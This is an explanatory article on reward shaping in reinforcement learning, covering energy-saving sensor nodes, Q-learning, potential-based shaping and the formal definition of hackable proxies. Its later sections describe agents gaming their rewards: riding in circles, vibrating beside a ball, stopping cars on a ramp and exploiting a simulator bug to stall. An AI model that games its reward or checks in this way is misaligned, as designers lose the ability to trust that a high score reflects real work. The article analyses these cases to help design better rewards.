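# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning and the unintended behaviour of systems rewarded for saving energy

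## What is reward shaping, and what does it mean to reward energy use?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Reward shaping adds extra reward for intermediate steps, so that the program can start learning before it has completed the whole task by chance. In battery-powered devices, engineers often reward low energy consumption, a well-charged battery, or a balance between the energy coming in and the energy going out. A device that learns from such a reward may save energy by doing its job less well.

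### A sensor that chooses how often to measure

Take a box on a post in a field that measures soil moisture and sends its readings to a server by radio. Engineers call it a sensor node: a small battery-powered device that measures, processes and transmits data. This one has a solar panel, so it relies on energy harvesting, which means collecting energy from light, motion or heat to supplement or replace a battery. Its most important setting is the duty cycle, the share of time for which it is active. As Murad, Kraemer and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Management of Energy-Harvesting IoT Nodes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe, engineers often set the duty cycle by hand for an entire family of devices and leave it constant, although the conditions around each node differ and change. (IoT, the Internet of Things, is the usual name for networked devices of this sort.)

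A learning program could choose the duty cycle instead. That program is the agent, and everything it cannot change at will is its environment. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, count even a robot's motors as part of the environment. By the same rule, the node's battery, panel and radio belong to the environment, and so does the calculation of the reward.

At the start of each hour the agent reads the state, here the battery level and the weather forecast. It then picks an action, either dense measurement (ten readings in the hour) or sparse measurement (two). During the hour the battery drains or fills, and then the agent receives a reward and reads the new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, for instance "dense when the battery is more than half full, sparse otherwise". This arrangement is called a Markov decision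 process, provided that the state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. For example, Murad and colleagues wanted to penalise abrupt changes of duty cycle, so they included the previous duty cycle in the state. Without it, the agent could not have known which choices would count as abrupt.

Now put numbers on the rewards. Suppose the designer values a dense hour at 6 points and a sparse hour at 2, because readings taken a few minutes apart largely repeat one another. An hour with a dead battery is worth 0. It is dusk, ten dark hours lie ahead, and the battery holds enough charge for twenty readings. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards, in which each later step counts less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

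G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, two dense hours followed by silence give 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4 points, while ten sparse hours give about 13.0, so the better policy is to ration the charge. With γ = 0.5, the same two plans give 9 and about 4 points, so the better policy is to drain the battery in two hours and stay silent until morning. The better policy changes only because later hours are given less weight, since the reward for each kind of hour is the same in both calculations.

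### How the agent finds a policy

The agent does not know these sums in advance and has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does so with a table. Each entry Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

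Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry among the actions a′ available in that state. Together, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the return, which improves on the old one because it includes the reward just received. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the update closes. Suppose the entry for "half-full battery, dense" is 8, the system earns 6 points in that hour, and the highest entry for the resulting low battery is 1. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9. With α = 0.1, the entry moves from 8 to 7.89, and the system learns through thousands of such small corrections.

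An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value could permanently overlook a better one, so most algorithms make it explore, for example by choosing at random in a small share of steps. Sutton and Barto compared agents with and without exploration on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each. The agent that never explored found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, it stopped trying the best action after a few disappointing early samples. An agent that explored one step in ten usually found the best action.

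Tables work only when there are few states and actions. Policy-gradient methods instead write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, and change the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. Murad and colleagues used a policy-gradient method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update may move the policy from the previous one. PPO can set a duty cycle to any value on a continuous scale.

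### From Skinner's pigeon to R + F

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for the method of successive approximation, in which a trainer first rewards a crude version of the desired behaviour and then, once the animal produces it often, rewards only closer versions. Skinner had described work on the principle in 1938, but according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he did not shape any behaviour by hand until 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. The term first appeared in print in 1951.

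In an article that year, Skinner explained how easy it was to train a dog. In response, a sceptical journalist from LOOK magazine brought a young Dalmatian to his laboratory and asked him to get her to run up a wall. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Peterson describes how Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall and gave the dog meat whenever her head rose above a chosen stripe, then moved on to a higher one. The training took twenty minutes. Skinner had put up the stripes to guide his own eye, but Peterson suspects that the dog had started using them as targets to jump at.

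Skinner's criterion moves. The dog that lifts her head to the lowest stripe earns meat at the beginning of the session and nothing at the end. Machine learning took over the name for an arrangement that is usually more static. The designer keeps the task reward R, which states what the agent is to achieve, and adds a shaping reward F for steps that seem to lead there:

R′ = R + F

The agent trains on R′, while the designer judges the result by R alone. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces this formula to Skinner's conditioning experiments and notes that in the classical version F stays fixed throughout learning. The agent therefore keeps being rewarded for crude approximations of the task. Sutton and Barto reserve the word "shaping" for Skinner's procedure, in which the reward changes step by step until it matches the real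 task, and they recommend it. They are much warier of supplementary rewards for subgoals (intermediate results that the designer expects to lead to the goal), since an agent may collect these rewards without ever achieving the goal.

Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, define reward shaping as a change to the reward that speeds up learning without altering the best policy. That is the aim, but an arbitrary F may alter the best policy, as researchers learned from an agent on a bicycle that rode in circles to collect its bonus. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one form of F, the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old, leaves the best policy unchanged.

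### Three practices under one name

People say "shaping" of at least three different things, and the node in the field can illustrate all of them.

Suppose the designer keeps the points for readings and adds 1 point for every hour that ends with the battery more than half full. This is shaping in the strict sense. Because the task reward is still there, the designer can run the policy after training and count only the points for readings to see whether the bonus has done harm.

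Many designers combine several measured quantities in a formula and use the result as the whole reward, called a composite reward, without ever writing down a separate task reward. Murad and colleagues describe a 2018 example by Aoudia and colleagues, who wanted a node to send as many data packets as possible without ever running out of energy. Their reward was the remaining energy, as a share of capacity, multiplied by the packet rate. Under this formula, sending four packets per minute on a half-full battery earns the same reward as sending two per minute on a full one. That trade-off may be sensible, but it results from multiplying the two quantities, and the aim of sending many packets without interruption does not imply it.

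In other cases the designer does want to save the resource. The owner of a building pays for electricity, so a heating controller that keeps the rooms equally warm with less of it has done a better job. The cost of energy then belongs in the task reward. Sutton and Barto give a similar example of a robot arm that earns 1 point for each object it puts in place and loses a little for jerky motion, because its designer wants smooth movement as well as speed. If the heating controller lets the rooms cool slightly to cut the bill, it is trading warmth for savings, and the owner cares about both. An owner who objects to the balance can change the weight given to energy cost in the reward.

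The code may look identical in all three cases, subtracting 0.1 for each unit of energy used. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the designer would be better off if the device did its full job and had energy left over. The building's owner would benefit by the amount saved. For a solar node whose battery will refill tomorrow, the surplus has no value. A node with a battery that nobody can recharge lies in between, because energy saved today allows more readings next year, but the saving is valuable only because of those readings.

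The distinction matters because most of the literature on sensor nodes uses composite rewards. Murad and colleagues found that almost all earlier work on such devices relied on hand-designed formulas, and that the designers seldom gave reasons to think their formulas captured the purpose of the application. They classify these formulas as reward shaping. Bahrpeyma restricts the term to rewards of the form R + F, which is the better usage for the mathematics because the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell compares the best policy under R + F with the best policy under R. The theorem gives no guarantee when there is no R.

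An engineer could fix this by stating R afterwards. Any composite reward C equals R + (C − R), so the engineer can treat C − R as the shaping reward and check whether it has the form the theorem requires. We have no particular reason to expect that form from a formula built by intuition.

### Why designers reward energy

Energy use is attractive as a reward signal mostly because it is easy to measure. A node can read its own battery level at every step, without a network connection or a delay. The value of its measurements is much harder to quantify immediately. This afternoon's soil readings may be useful only if a farmer acts on them next week, and the node never receives that information.

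There is also a historical reason for basing rewards on energy. Earlier researchers used algorithms that needed a short list of states and actions. Murad and colleagues argue that these algorithms learned more easily from rewards based on indirect indicators, such as an energy budget. However, these indicators match the real goals only imperfectly. In their own design, Murad and colleagues removed energy from the reward because they saw it as "only a resource to be managed", but they kept a penalty for an empty battery.

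Sutton and Barto's best-known example of a battery-powered agent follows the same pattern. A mobile robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, return to its base to recharge. It earns 1 point for each can and loses 3 each time its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. The robot observes its charge, but it earns no points for recharging or for having a full battery. If it learns to recharge at the right moment, that is because recharging leads to more cans and fewer rescues.

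Designers of energy-harvesting nodes have often aimed for energy neutrality rather than low consumption. Kansal and colleagues introduced the concept in 2007. A node is energy-neutral if it consumes no more energy than it harvests over a given period. Because the harvest varies from day to day, later researchers redefined the goal as a small gap between the current battery level and a target, and rewarded the agent for keeping to it.

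Both versions describe the battery but not the measurements the node takes. A node that sleeps all day uses almost no energy and meets Kansal's definition. A node with a high battery level may also be wasting energy. In Murad and colleagues' simulator, as in any real battery, charge cannot exceed capacity, so any surplus from the solar panel is lost. On a bright day, a node with a full battery could therefore take more readings without draining it, using energy that would otherwise be wasted.

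## Why does rewarding subgoals speed up learning?

The agent on the soil sensor earns points every hour, so it can start learning on its first day. In many other tasks, the agent earns nothing until it has finished. For example, a simulated hunter might have to find an axe, catch a deer and eat it, with a reward only for the meal. If it uses Q-learning and its table starts at 0, every correction to the table is 0 until the first meal, so even a thousand failed hunts leave the table unchanged. This is called the sparse-reward problem, because the agent has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn anything about reaching it. Martin (2004) notes in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* that the probability of a random policy reaching the goal can be "vanishingly small".

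*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the hunting task, also estimates how hard it is. If each of the three subtasks takes 5 correct moves in a row and the hunter chooses at random among 4 moves, the paper's formula implies that it will complete the whole sequence about once in 4¹⁵ attempts, or roughly once in a billion. If the hunter can learn the subtasks one at a time, it needs only about 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 attempts. Real tasks are usually easier, because the agent can correct a wrong move.

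### A corridor of twenty cells

The saving is easy to calculate in a corridor, where the agent can undo every wrong step. The agent starts against a wall, 20 cells from the goal. At each step it moves one cell forward or back with equal probability, except at the wall, where it can only go forward. Leaving the first cell takes 1 step. From any later cell, the agent steps back half the time and has to return to that cell, so each cell takes 2 more steps on average than the one before it. The averages are therefore 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 39, and the agent takes an average of 20² = 400 steps to reach the goal.

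Now the designer marks every fifth cell and gives a bonus only the first time the agent reaches each marker in an attempt, so that pacing back and forth over it earns nothing more. The agent reaches the first marker after 5² = 25 steps on average. Suppose it has then learned this stretch well enough to return at once whenever it slips back. The learned stretch then acts as a wall behind it, so the next five cells take another 25 steps on average. The four stretches take about 4 × 25 = 100 steps, a quarter of the original time. In general, m equal stretches divide the time by m, since m × (20/m)² = 400/m.

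This calculation is idealised because it assumes that slipping back takes no time. If we count the two steps of each slip, one back and one forward, the total rises to 130. If the agent also has to start again from the wall after each marker, it walks another 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 steps through cells it has already learned to cross. The calculation also assumes that a single reward is enough to learn a stretch, but most algorithms need far more than one.

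### Credit and foresight

When a Q-learning agent reaches the end of the corridor for the first time, only the table entry for its last step changes, because all the earlier steps led to cells whose estimates were still 0. On the next run, the entry for the step before it can change. If the agent walked straight to the goal every time, the changes would spread back one cell per run and reach the first cell on the twentieth run. With a rewarded marker every five cells, they would reach it on the fifth. Good starting estimates would help in much the same way, and Wiewiora (2003) proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to a particular choice of starting estimates.

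Delay also makes a reward harder to interpret, because more decisions come between an action and the reward, and any of them may have been responsible. Laud and DeJong (2003) call the number of decisions before accurate feedback the reward horizon in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the best policy visits, the agent can identify the best next action by comparing outcomes over H steps. The difference between the best policy and the alternatives must also be large enough, relative to the noise, to detect in a reasonable number of trials.

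Laud and DeJong then describe a simple algorithm that tries every policy over H steps, picks the first action of the most successful one and moves on to the next state. Its running time grows exponentially with H. In the corridor, where there are two moves, it would have to compare 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences of twenty steps, but only 2⁵ = 32 sequences of five. The running time depends on the number of states that matter to a good policy, not on the total number of states. Few people would use this brute-force algorithm in practice, so Laud and DeJong also tested ordinary Q-learning. Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce the learning curves, which rise faster as the horizon shrinks. The horizon is longest with no shaping and shortest with a reward for every action.

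The soil sensor's task also has a long horizon, even though the sensor receives points every hour. At dusk it chooses between two dense hours and ten sparse ones. With γ = 0.9, the sparse plan overtakes the dense one only in the ninth hour, so an agent that estimates rewards less far ahead will drain the battery. If the designer deducts 0.6 points for the energy used in each reading, a dense hour is worth 6 − 6 = 0 points and a sparse hour 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The agent can then find the better action by looking one hour ahead, because the designer has already accounted for the later hours in the deduction. This is useful as long as energy is scarce, but at noon, with a full battery and the sun out, the same deduction would still favour two readings over ten.

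Later experiments support the connection between horizon and speed. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan gave agents a rough estimate of the value of each state and shortened how far ahead they had to plan. They varied the amount of shortening on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and traced the faster learning to the shorter horizon combined with guidance from the estimates. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proposes a related measure, roughly the number of steps an agent must search ahead if it judges everything beyond them by acting at random. Changes in this measure accurately predicted how shaping would change the number of samples needed by PPO and by DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table.

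### How many samples can shaping save?

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, wrote that the benefits of shaping were still largely folk knowledge, and proved a bound for one kind of agent. This agent stores its estimates in a table and explores by adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) of the best return obtainable from each state, and a factor β such that the true value never exceeds βṼ(s). The agent explores less where the guess is low, and caps its own estimate for each state at βṼ(s). If the cap shows that one branch of a maze must be worse than another, the agent abandons that branch after a few visits and never searches the cells behind it.

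Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, which is the total reward that the agent loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term of their bound is

H · β · Ṽmax · √(n · |A| · T)

where H is now the length of an episode, Ṽmax the highest guess, |A| the number of actions and n the number of states that the guess cannot rule out. For the same algorithm without shaping, n is the number of all states and a second factor of H takes the place of βṼmax. Since the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to √(n/T), the number of episodes needed for a given average performance is proportional to n. A guess that eliminates half of the maze roughly halves the training time.

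The upper limit on regret also includes a term that grows only slowly with T but can be large when the abandoned actions are almost as good as the best one. The limit applies to an algorithm that uses the designer's guess to direct its exploration, and isn't guaranteed to hold for an ordinary agent that simply adds F to its reward.

In their simulations, Gupta and colleagues placed a single reward in each of three mazes and made the guesses by distorting the true values at random. A designer who doesn't already know the solution has to guess without those values. The agents with shaping had the lowest regret in all three mazes. The gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and the whole right-hand side is useless, but much smaller in a single corridor.

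This differs from the fourfold saving calculated above because the comparison uses a different agent. A random walker spends most of its time retracing its steps, whereas an agent that seeks out untried actions has only one way to go in a single corridor and soon reaches the end unaided. The saving from shaping therefore depends on how badly the agent would explore without it.

### Experiments with robots and simulated agents

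In an early demonstration, *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, Mataric (1994) had physical robots learn to forage, a task in which the reward for the final delivery comes late and sensor noise can easily disrupt learning. She rewarded intermediate events and added "progress estimators", which give a robot positive or negative feedback based on its measurable progress towards its current goal. The estimators also made a robot less likely to get credit for an inappropriate action that happened to precede a success. According to Laud and DeJong, successive levels of shaping improved performance at the end of a fixed training period. In related work, a group of four robots learned the task together.

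*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) took its subgoals from language. Agents in a grid world received instructions such as "put the purple ball next to the blue key", with a reward only for success. The researchers trained one classifier to recognise when an agent had completed a simpler subtask, such as "go to a purple ball", and a second to learn which subtasks were relevant to each task. The second classifier initially treated every subtask as relevant. Each time the agent succeeded at a task again, the program kept only the subtasks that had also been part of its earlier successes. The agent earned a bonus for each relevant subtask it completed, at most once per attempt. The program took these bonuses back at the end of a successful attempt, so that success was worth the same as it would have been without them.

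Mirchandani and colleagues compared this method with plain PPO and an earlier language-based form of shaping, using six tasks and three training runs per method. Their agents clearly learned from less experience in four tasks. The relative advantage was greater with two rooms than with one, as expected if the difficulty lies in finding the reward. Another task required the agent to fetch a key of the right colour to open a locked door. Agents exploring at random rarely got that far, but a bonus for picking up objects soon led the agent to the key. However, with only three runs per method, the results could owe a good deal to chance, and the published learning curves do not give a single figure for the speed-up.

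Designers can also derive the shaping reward from recorded data. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) did this in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*. They hid the angle of Hopper's thigh joint, one of the eleven quantities that describe its state, from the agent. A standard learning program then performed less than half as well as one with full information. To help it, they estimated the value of each state from recordings of agents that could sense everything, and rewarded the learner for moving to states with higher estimates.

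The recorded agents acted on information that the learner lacks, so their results can mislead it. Juliani and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on each state's value, assuming the best possible outcome whenever the recorded agents had chosen a different action. They report that this shaping consistently beat both unshaped training and two shaping methods that ignore the hidden information. The comparison with unshaped training slightly favours the shaped agent, which had recordings that the unshaped one lacked. But the two other shaping methods also used recordings, so the way of extracting the reward evidently mattered.

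### When subgoal rewards bring no gain

Rewarding a subgoal helps only if the subgoal is easier to reach than the goal. In one of Mirchandani and colleagues' tasks, many instructions required little more than going to an object and then opening it or picking it up. Finding the object was nearly the whole task, so a bonus for finding it brought no improvement, though it did no harm. The gain was marginal in another task, which had more than 1.5 million possible instructions. The agent rarely saw the same instruction twice, and the program could not identify which subtasks were relevant.

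The system must also recognise the subgoal reliably. Mirchandani and colleagues normally trained their first classifier on 15,000 positive and negative examples, but 2,000 worked just as well. With 500, the agent's performance declined. With 100, the classifier was right only 66% of the time, and the agent's learning broke down. Gupta and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their corridors, where poor guesses along the few routes to the goal seriously slowed the agent's learning. In an open grid, which offers many routes, the guesses had to be very poor to do much harm.

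Co-Reyes and colleagues most directly challenged this approach by asking whether it would be better to make the training world easier without changing the reward. In their version of the hunting task, some deer at first walked towards the agent. Once it had eaten those, only deer that ran away were left. In a factory task, the agent had to make an axe from wood and metal it got from workers, who at first came to meet it. All agents trained without restarts and earned 100 points for each completed task. For comparison, other agents trained in the original world with subgoal rewards. Some of these earned a point for picking up an object and lost a little for every cell between them and the next subgoal. Others earned the point only once and lost 100 for dropping the object.

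The researchers trained each kind of agent ten times and tested it on 100 versions of the original, harder task. Agents from the easier worlds did better on every task, most clearly in hunting and in the factory. In the original factory, an agent moving at random took 908 steps on average to earn its first reward, compared with 407 in the easier one. As in the corridor, the agent reached its first reward sooner, but here the reward itself was unchanged. When the researchers added walls to a related task, agents rewarded for closeness to the next subgoal got trapped in corners, probably because the nearest point to an object can be on the wrong side of a wall.

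Only a designer who controls the training world can use this alternative. In a simulator, a solar node could begin with a run of sunny weeks, but nobody can choose the weather for a node that learns in the field. The two methods can also be combined, and Co-Reyes and colleagues had good results when they added a point for each pickup in the easier worlds. In the original hunting world, though, some agents learned the subgoals and got no further. One that was rewarded for closeness walked up to the axe and then to the deer without touching either. Another picked up the axe, collected its point and stood still until the time ran out.

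## How does a shaping reward teach the wrong behaviour?

The simulated hunter that stood still with its axe had failed to learn how to earn more of its training reward, which offered another 100 points for eating a deer. Other agents behave just as oddly while earning as much as their reward allows. In that case the reward is at fault, and longer training only makes the odd behaviour more reliable.

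### Riding in circles

The standard example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to teach an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At every step the agent chose one of nine combinations of a torque on the handlebars and a sideways shift of weight. In *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv gives the reward for balancing as 0 for each step and −1 for a fall, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The agent therefore gains by delaying its next fall, since the penalty for a fall on the hundredth step, discounted to the start, is only 0.37.

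In the popular article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could even stay upright for 1,000 seconds. In one run, none of the first 151 rides was longer than 7 metres.

An agent at that stage will not reach a distant goal by chance. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of study notes (FF, 2021), the researchers therefore added a reward for progress towards the goal but deducted nothing when the agent rode away again. The agent learned to ride in circles. On a circle 30 metres across, with the goal far away, each lap is 94 metres long and contains 30 metres of progress. Circling earns about a third as much reward per metre as riding straight, but it can continue indefinitely, while the straight ride ends at the goal. If the goal is a kilometre away,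 and ignoring discounting, the circling agent has collected more progress reward than the direct one after about 3.1 kilometres. If the researchers had deducted as much for each metre of retreat as they gave for each metre of progress, the rewards on every lap would have added up to zero, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives a different cause for the circling. In his version, the designers added a bonus for balancing, and the agent kept collecting it because turning towards the goal might have made it fall. That could also produce circles, but it fits poorly with the balancing reward Randløv describes, which penalises falling and gives no bonus for staying up.

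Parr's other example is a soccer robot. Its designer rewards it for scoring and, because goals are rare, adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" next to the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. Suppose that each new touch takes four steps and pays 1 point on the last of them. With γ = 0.99, touching the ball for ever is worth

γ³ + γ⁷ + γ¹¹ + … = γ³ / (1 − γ⁴) ≈ 24.6

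If the robot could instead score on the tenth step, it would earn 20 points and end the attempt, for a discounted value of 20γ⁹ ≈ 18.3. The best policy is to vibrate for ever, because after each touch the robot is back where it started and faces the same choice. Even a robot one step from scoring would do better to walk nine steps back to the ball and vibrate, for 22.5 points instead of 20.

The obvious fix is to make goals worth more, but Parr warns that this is tricky to balance in practice. In this example, a goal ten steps away must be worth about 27 points to beat the loop, and one fifty steps away about 40. The discount factor also matters, because giving future rewards more weight makes an endless loop more attractive, even though it helped the soil sensor ration its charge. With γ = 0.95, the loop is worth only 4.6 points and the goal 12.6, so the robot shoots, whereas with γ = 0.999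 the loop is worth about 250.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. The same problem arises when a game's own score includes a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, mention three Atari games (Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist) in which earlier researchers saw agents repeat the same cycle of moves to keep collecting a small reward.

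### When doing nothing earns the most

A penalty can be as harmful as a bonus. Suppose a delivery robot earns 5 points for each parcel, uses 2 units of energy to deliver it, and loses w points per unit of energy. A delivery is then worth 5 − 2w points and standing still is worth 0. Once w exceeds 2.5, which is the value of a parcel per unit of energy, the best policy is never to move. In general, doing nothing is best when w > v/e for every act the agent could perform, where v is the act's value and e is the energy it uses. A sensor node stops transmitting for the same reason if its designer sets the energy penalty too high.

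The best policy changes abruptly as w increases. At w = 2.4 a delivery still earns 0.2 points, so the best policy is to deliver parcels all day, while at w = 2.6 it loses 0.2 points and the best policy is to deliver none. A designer who raises the weight gradually may see no decline in deliveries until they stop. If some parcels have further to go than others, the robot gives up the distant ones first, which provides some warning. The effect of the weight also depends on the unit of energy. A programmer who switches the energy reading from watt-hours to joules without changing w multiplies the energy penalty by 3,600.

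A reward can encourage inaction even when it doesn't penalise energy use. Pan and colleagues trained agents to control a few self-driving cars that had to merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The aim was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones avoided slowing the traffic by stopping their cars on the ramp, which left the passengers stuck there.

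Suppose the reward is the average speed of twenty cars, one of which is waiting to merge. If it merges, all twenty travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other nineteen continue at 30, and the average is 28.5. The reward is therefore higher when that car remains stopped, even though it never reaches its destination.

### Ending the attempt early, or never

In a task that never ends, adding the same amount c to the reward at every step does not change the best policy, because every policy gains c/(1 − γ). In a task that can end, a policy that lasts N steps gains c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which depends on N. The added reward therefore favours longer attempts if c is positive and shorter ones if c is negative.

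Designers often use a penalty per step to make an agent hurry. In one of Randløv's tasks, a car on a race track lost 1 point for every step it took without reaching the finish and 2 points for hitting the edge of the track, with a discount factor of γ = 0.98. A car that reaches the finish in fifteen steps loses about 12 points. This reward works as long as only reaching the finish ends the run. If hitting the edge also ended the run, a car that hit it on the third step would lose only about 4 points, so the best policy would be to crash.

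In *agents random behavior*, a thread on the Unity game engine's forum, a contributor suspected something similar in an agent that lost 0.25 points when it fell. The agent also lost 0.001 points per step, multiplied by its speed, whenever it headed directly away from the next waypoint. At a speed of 10, it would lose as many points in 25 steps in the wrong direction as in a fall, so it might have lost fewer points by falling early. This was only a guess, but the reward formula allows it.

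A bonus at every step causes the opposite problem. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 points per step is worth 10 points if the attempt never ends, so if reaching a goal worth 5 points ends the bonus, the agent does better to stay away. Pan and colleagues saw this kind of stalling in Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies up a river and shoots at enemies. They rewarded the agent for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and measured success by the game's own score. Agents with larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulation keeps running, which let them survive without moving or shooting.

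Here a designer could repair the simulator or change the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates the two cases. If the agent performs badly through behaviour that the scoring rules allow, the designer generally has to revise the reward. If it exploits a glitch or an omission in the simulator, the designer usually has to fix the simulator. The boundary is fuzzy, according to the paper, because the reward and the simulator together define the task. In Riverraid, fixing the bug would have stopped this trick, but the survival bonus would still have favoured any other way of stalling.

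### When the reward is right and the agent still fails

If the delivery robot's energy penalty has weight w = 1, a successful delivery earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, so the best policy is to deliver parcels. But an untrained robot drops most of them. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, an attempt earns 0.5 points on average and loses 2 to the energy penalty, for a net loss of 1.5. Standing still scores zero. The robot would have to succeed in more than 40% of its attempts to score better than it would by standing still, and a learning algorithm that follows the average reward will make attempts rarer long before the robot reaches that rate. With fewer attempts, the robot gets less practice and may never improve.

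The motionless robot has reached a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a very different policy would earn much more. According to *Keeping Your Distance*, a simple reward for closeness to the goal often fails because it leaves learning vulnerable to local optima. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points per step for every cell between it and a goal worth 20 points. It stands in a dead end, 3 cells from the goal in a straight line, and the way round takes 12 steps and leads up to 8 cells away. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses 30 points if it stays in the dead end forever and earns at least 9 if it takes the detour. The detour is better by nearly 40 points, but its first step loses more points than standing still, and an agent that has never reached the goal has no estimate of the 20 points at the end. The agents that Co-Reyes and colleagues found trapped in corners were probably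 in this position.

At w = 3, a perfectly skilled robot would lose a point on every delivery, so it would stand still too. It would look the same as the robot that failed to learn at w = 1, but the two problems need different fixes. At w = 1, the designer can keep the final reward and help the robot learn, for example by starting with lighter parcels or demonstrating a few deliveries. The designer can also start with w = 0.2, at which even a beginner's attempts earn 0.1 points on average, and raise it to 1 once deliveries are reliable. At w = 3, none of this helps for long, because a robot that learns to deliver will then learn to stop, so the designer has to lower w permanently.

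One simple check is to write a crude delivery program by hand and calculate what it would earn under the training reward. If it earns more than the trained robot, the robot has missed a better policy. If it earns less, the reward ranks standing still above making a delivery, and a better learning algorithm won't change that. The check depends on the quality of the handwritten program, since a very clumsy one might lose points where a skilled robot could gain them under the same reward.

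A bad reward can also go unnoticed because the agent learns poorly. Skalse and colleagues point out that agents often settle on policies that are not the best available, so better training can suddenly produce a new kind of behaviour. In an example they mention, one group of researchers working with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, found a cartwheeling movement that earned so much more reward than all previous policies that it broke the simulator. A soccer robot may likewise play properly for months because it has not discovered the trick of vibrating.

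### Is any proxy completely safe?

A reward often measures a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. If optimising the proxy leads to poor results on the true reward, researchers speak of reward hacking. Since nobody can predict which policies an agent will pass through as it learns, Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be safe along every possible route. They write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the returns of a policy π under two reward functions, and call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

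J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if changing from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the return under one and worsens the return under the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Any increase in the proxy score is then at least 1 point, and neglecting the kitchen loses the owner at most 1 point, so a higher proxy score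 never leaves the owner worse off.

The proviso is crucial when the robot can choose at random, as many learning agents do. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which scores 1 under the proxy and 1 for the owner. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, which scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 for the owner. An agent that switches from the second policy to the first raises its proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the owner's return by 0.9.

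Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They proved that, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, this is possible only if both functions rank all policies in the same order, or if one gives every policy the same return and so teaches nothing. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with discounting, and an agent that can randomise can adjust those frequencies by small amounts. For each reward function, the direction of adjustment that raises the return fastest is the same at every policy. If two reward functions have different directions, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other.

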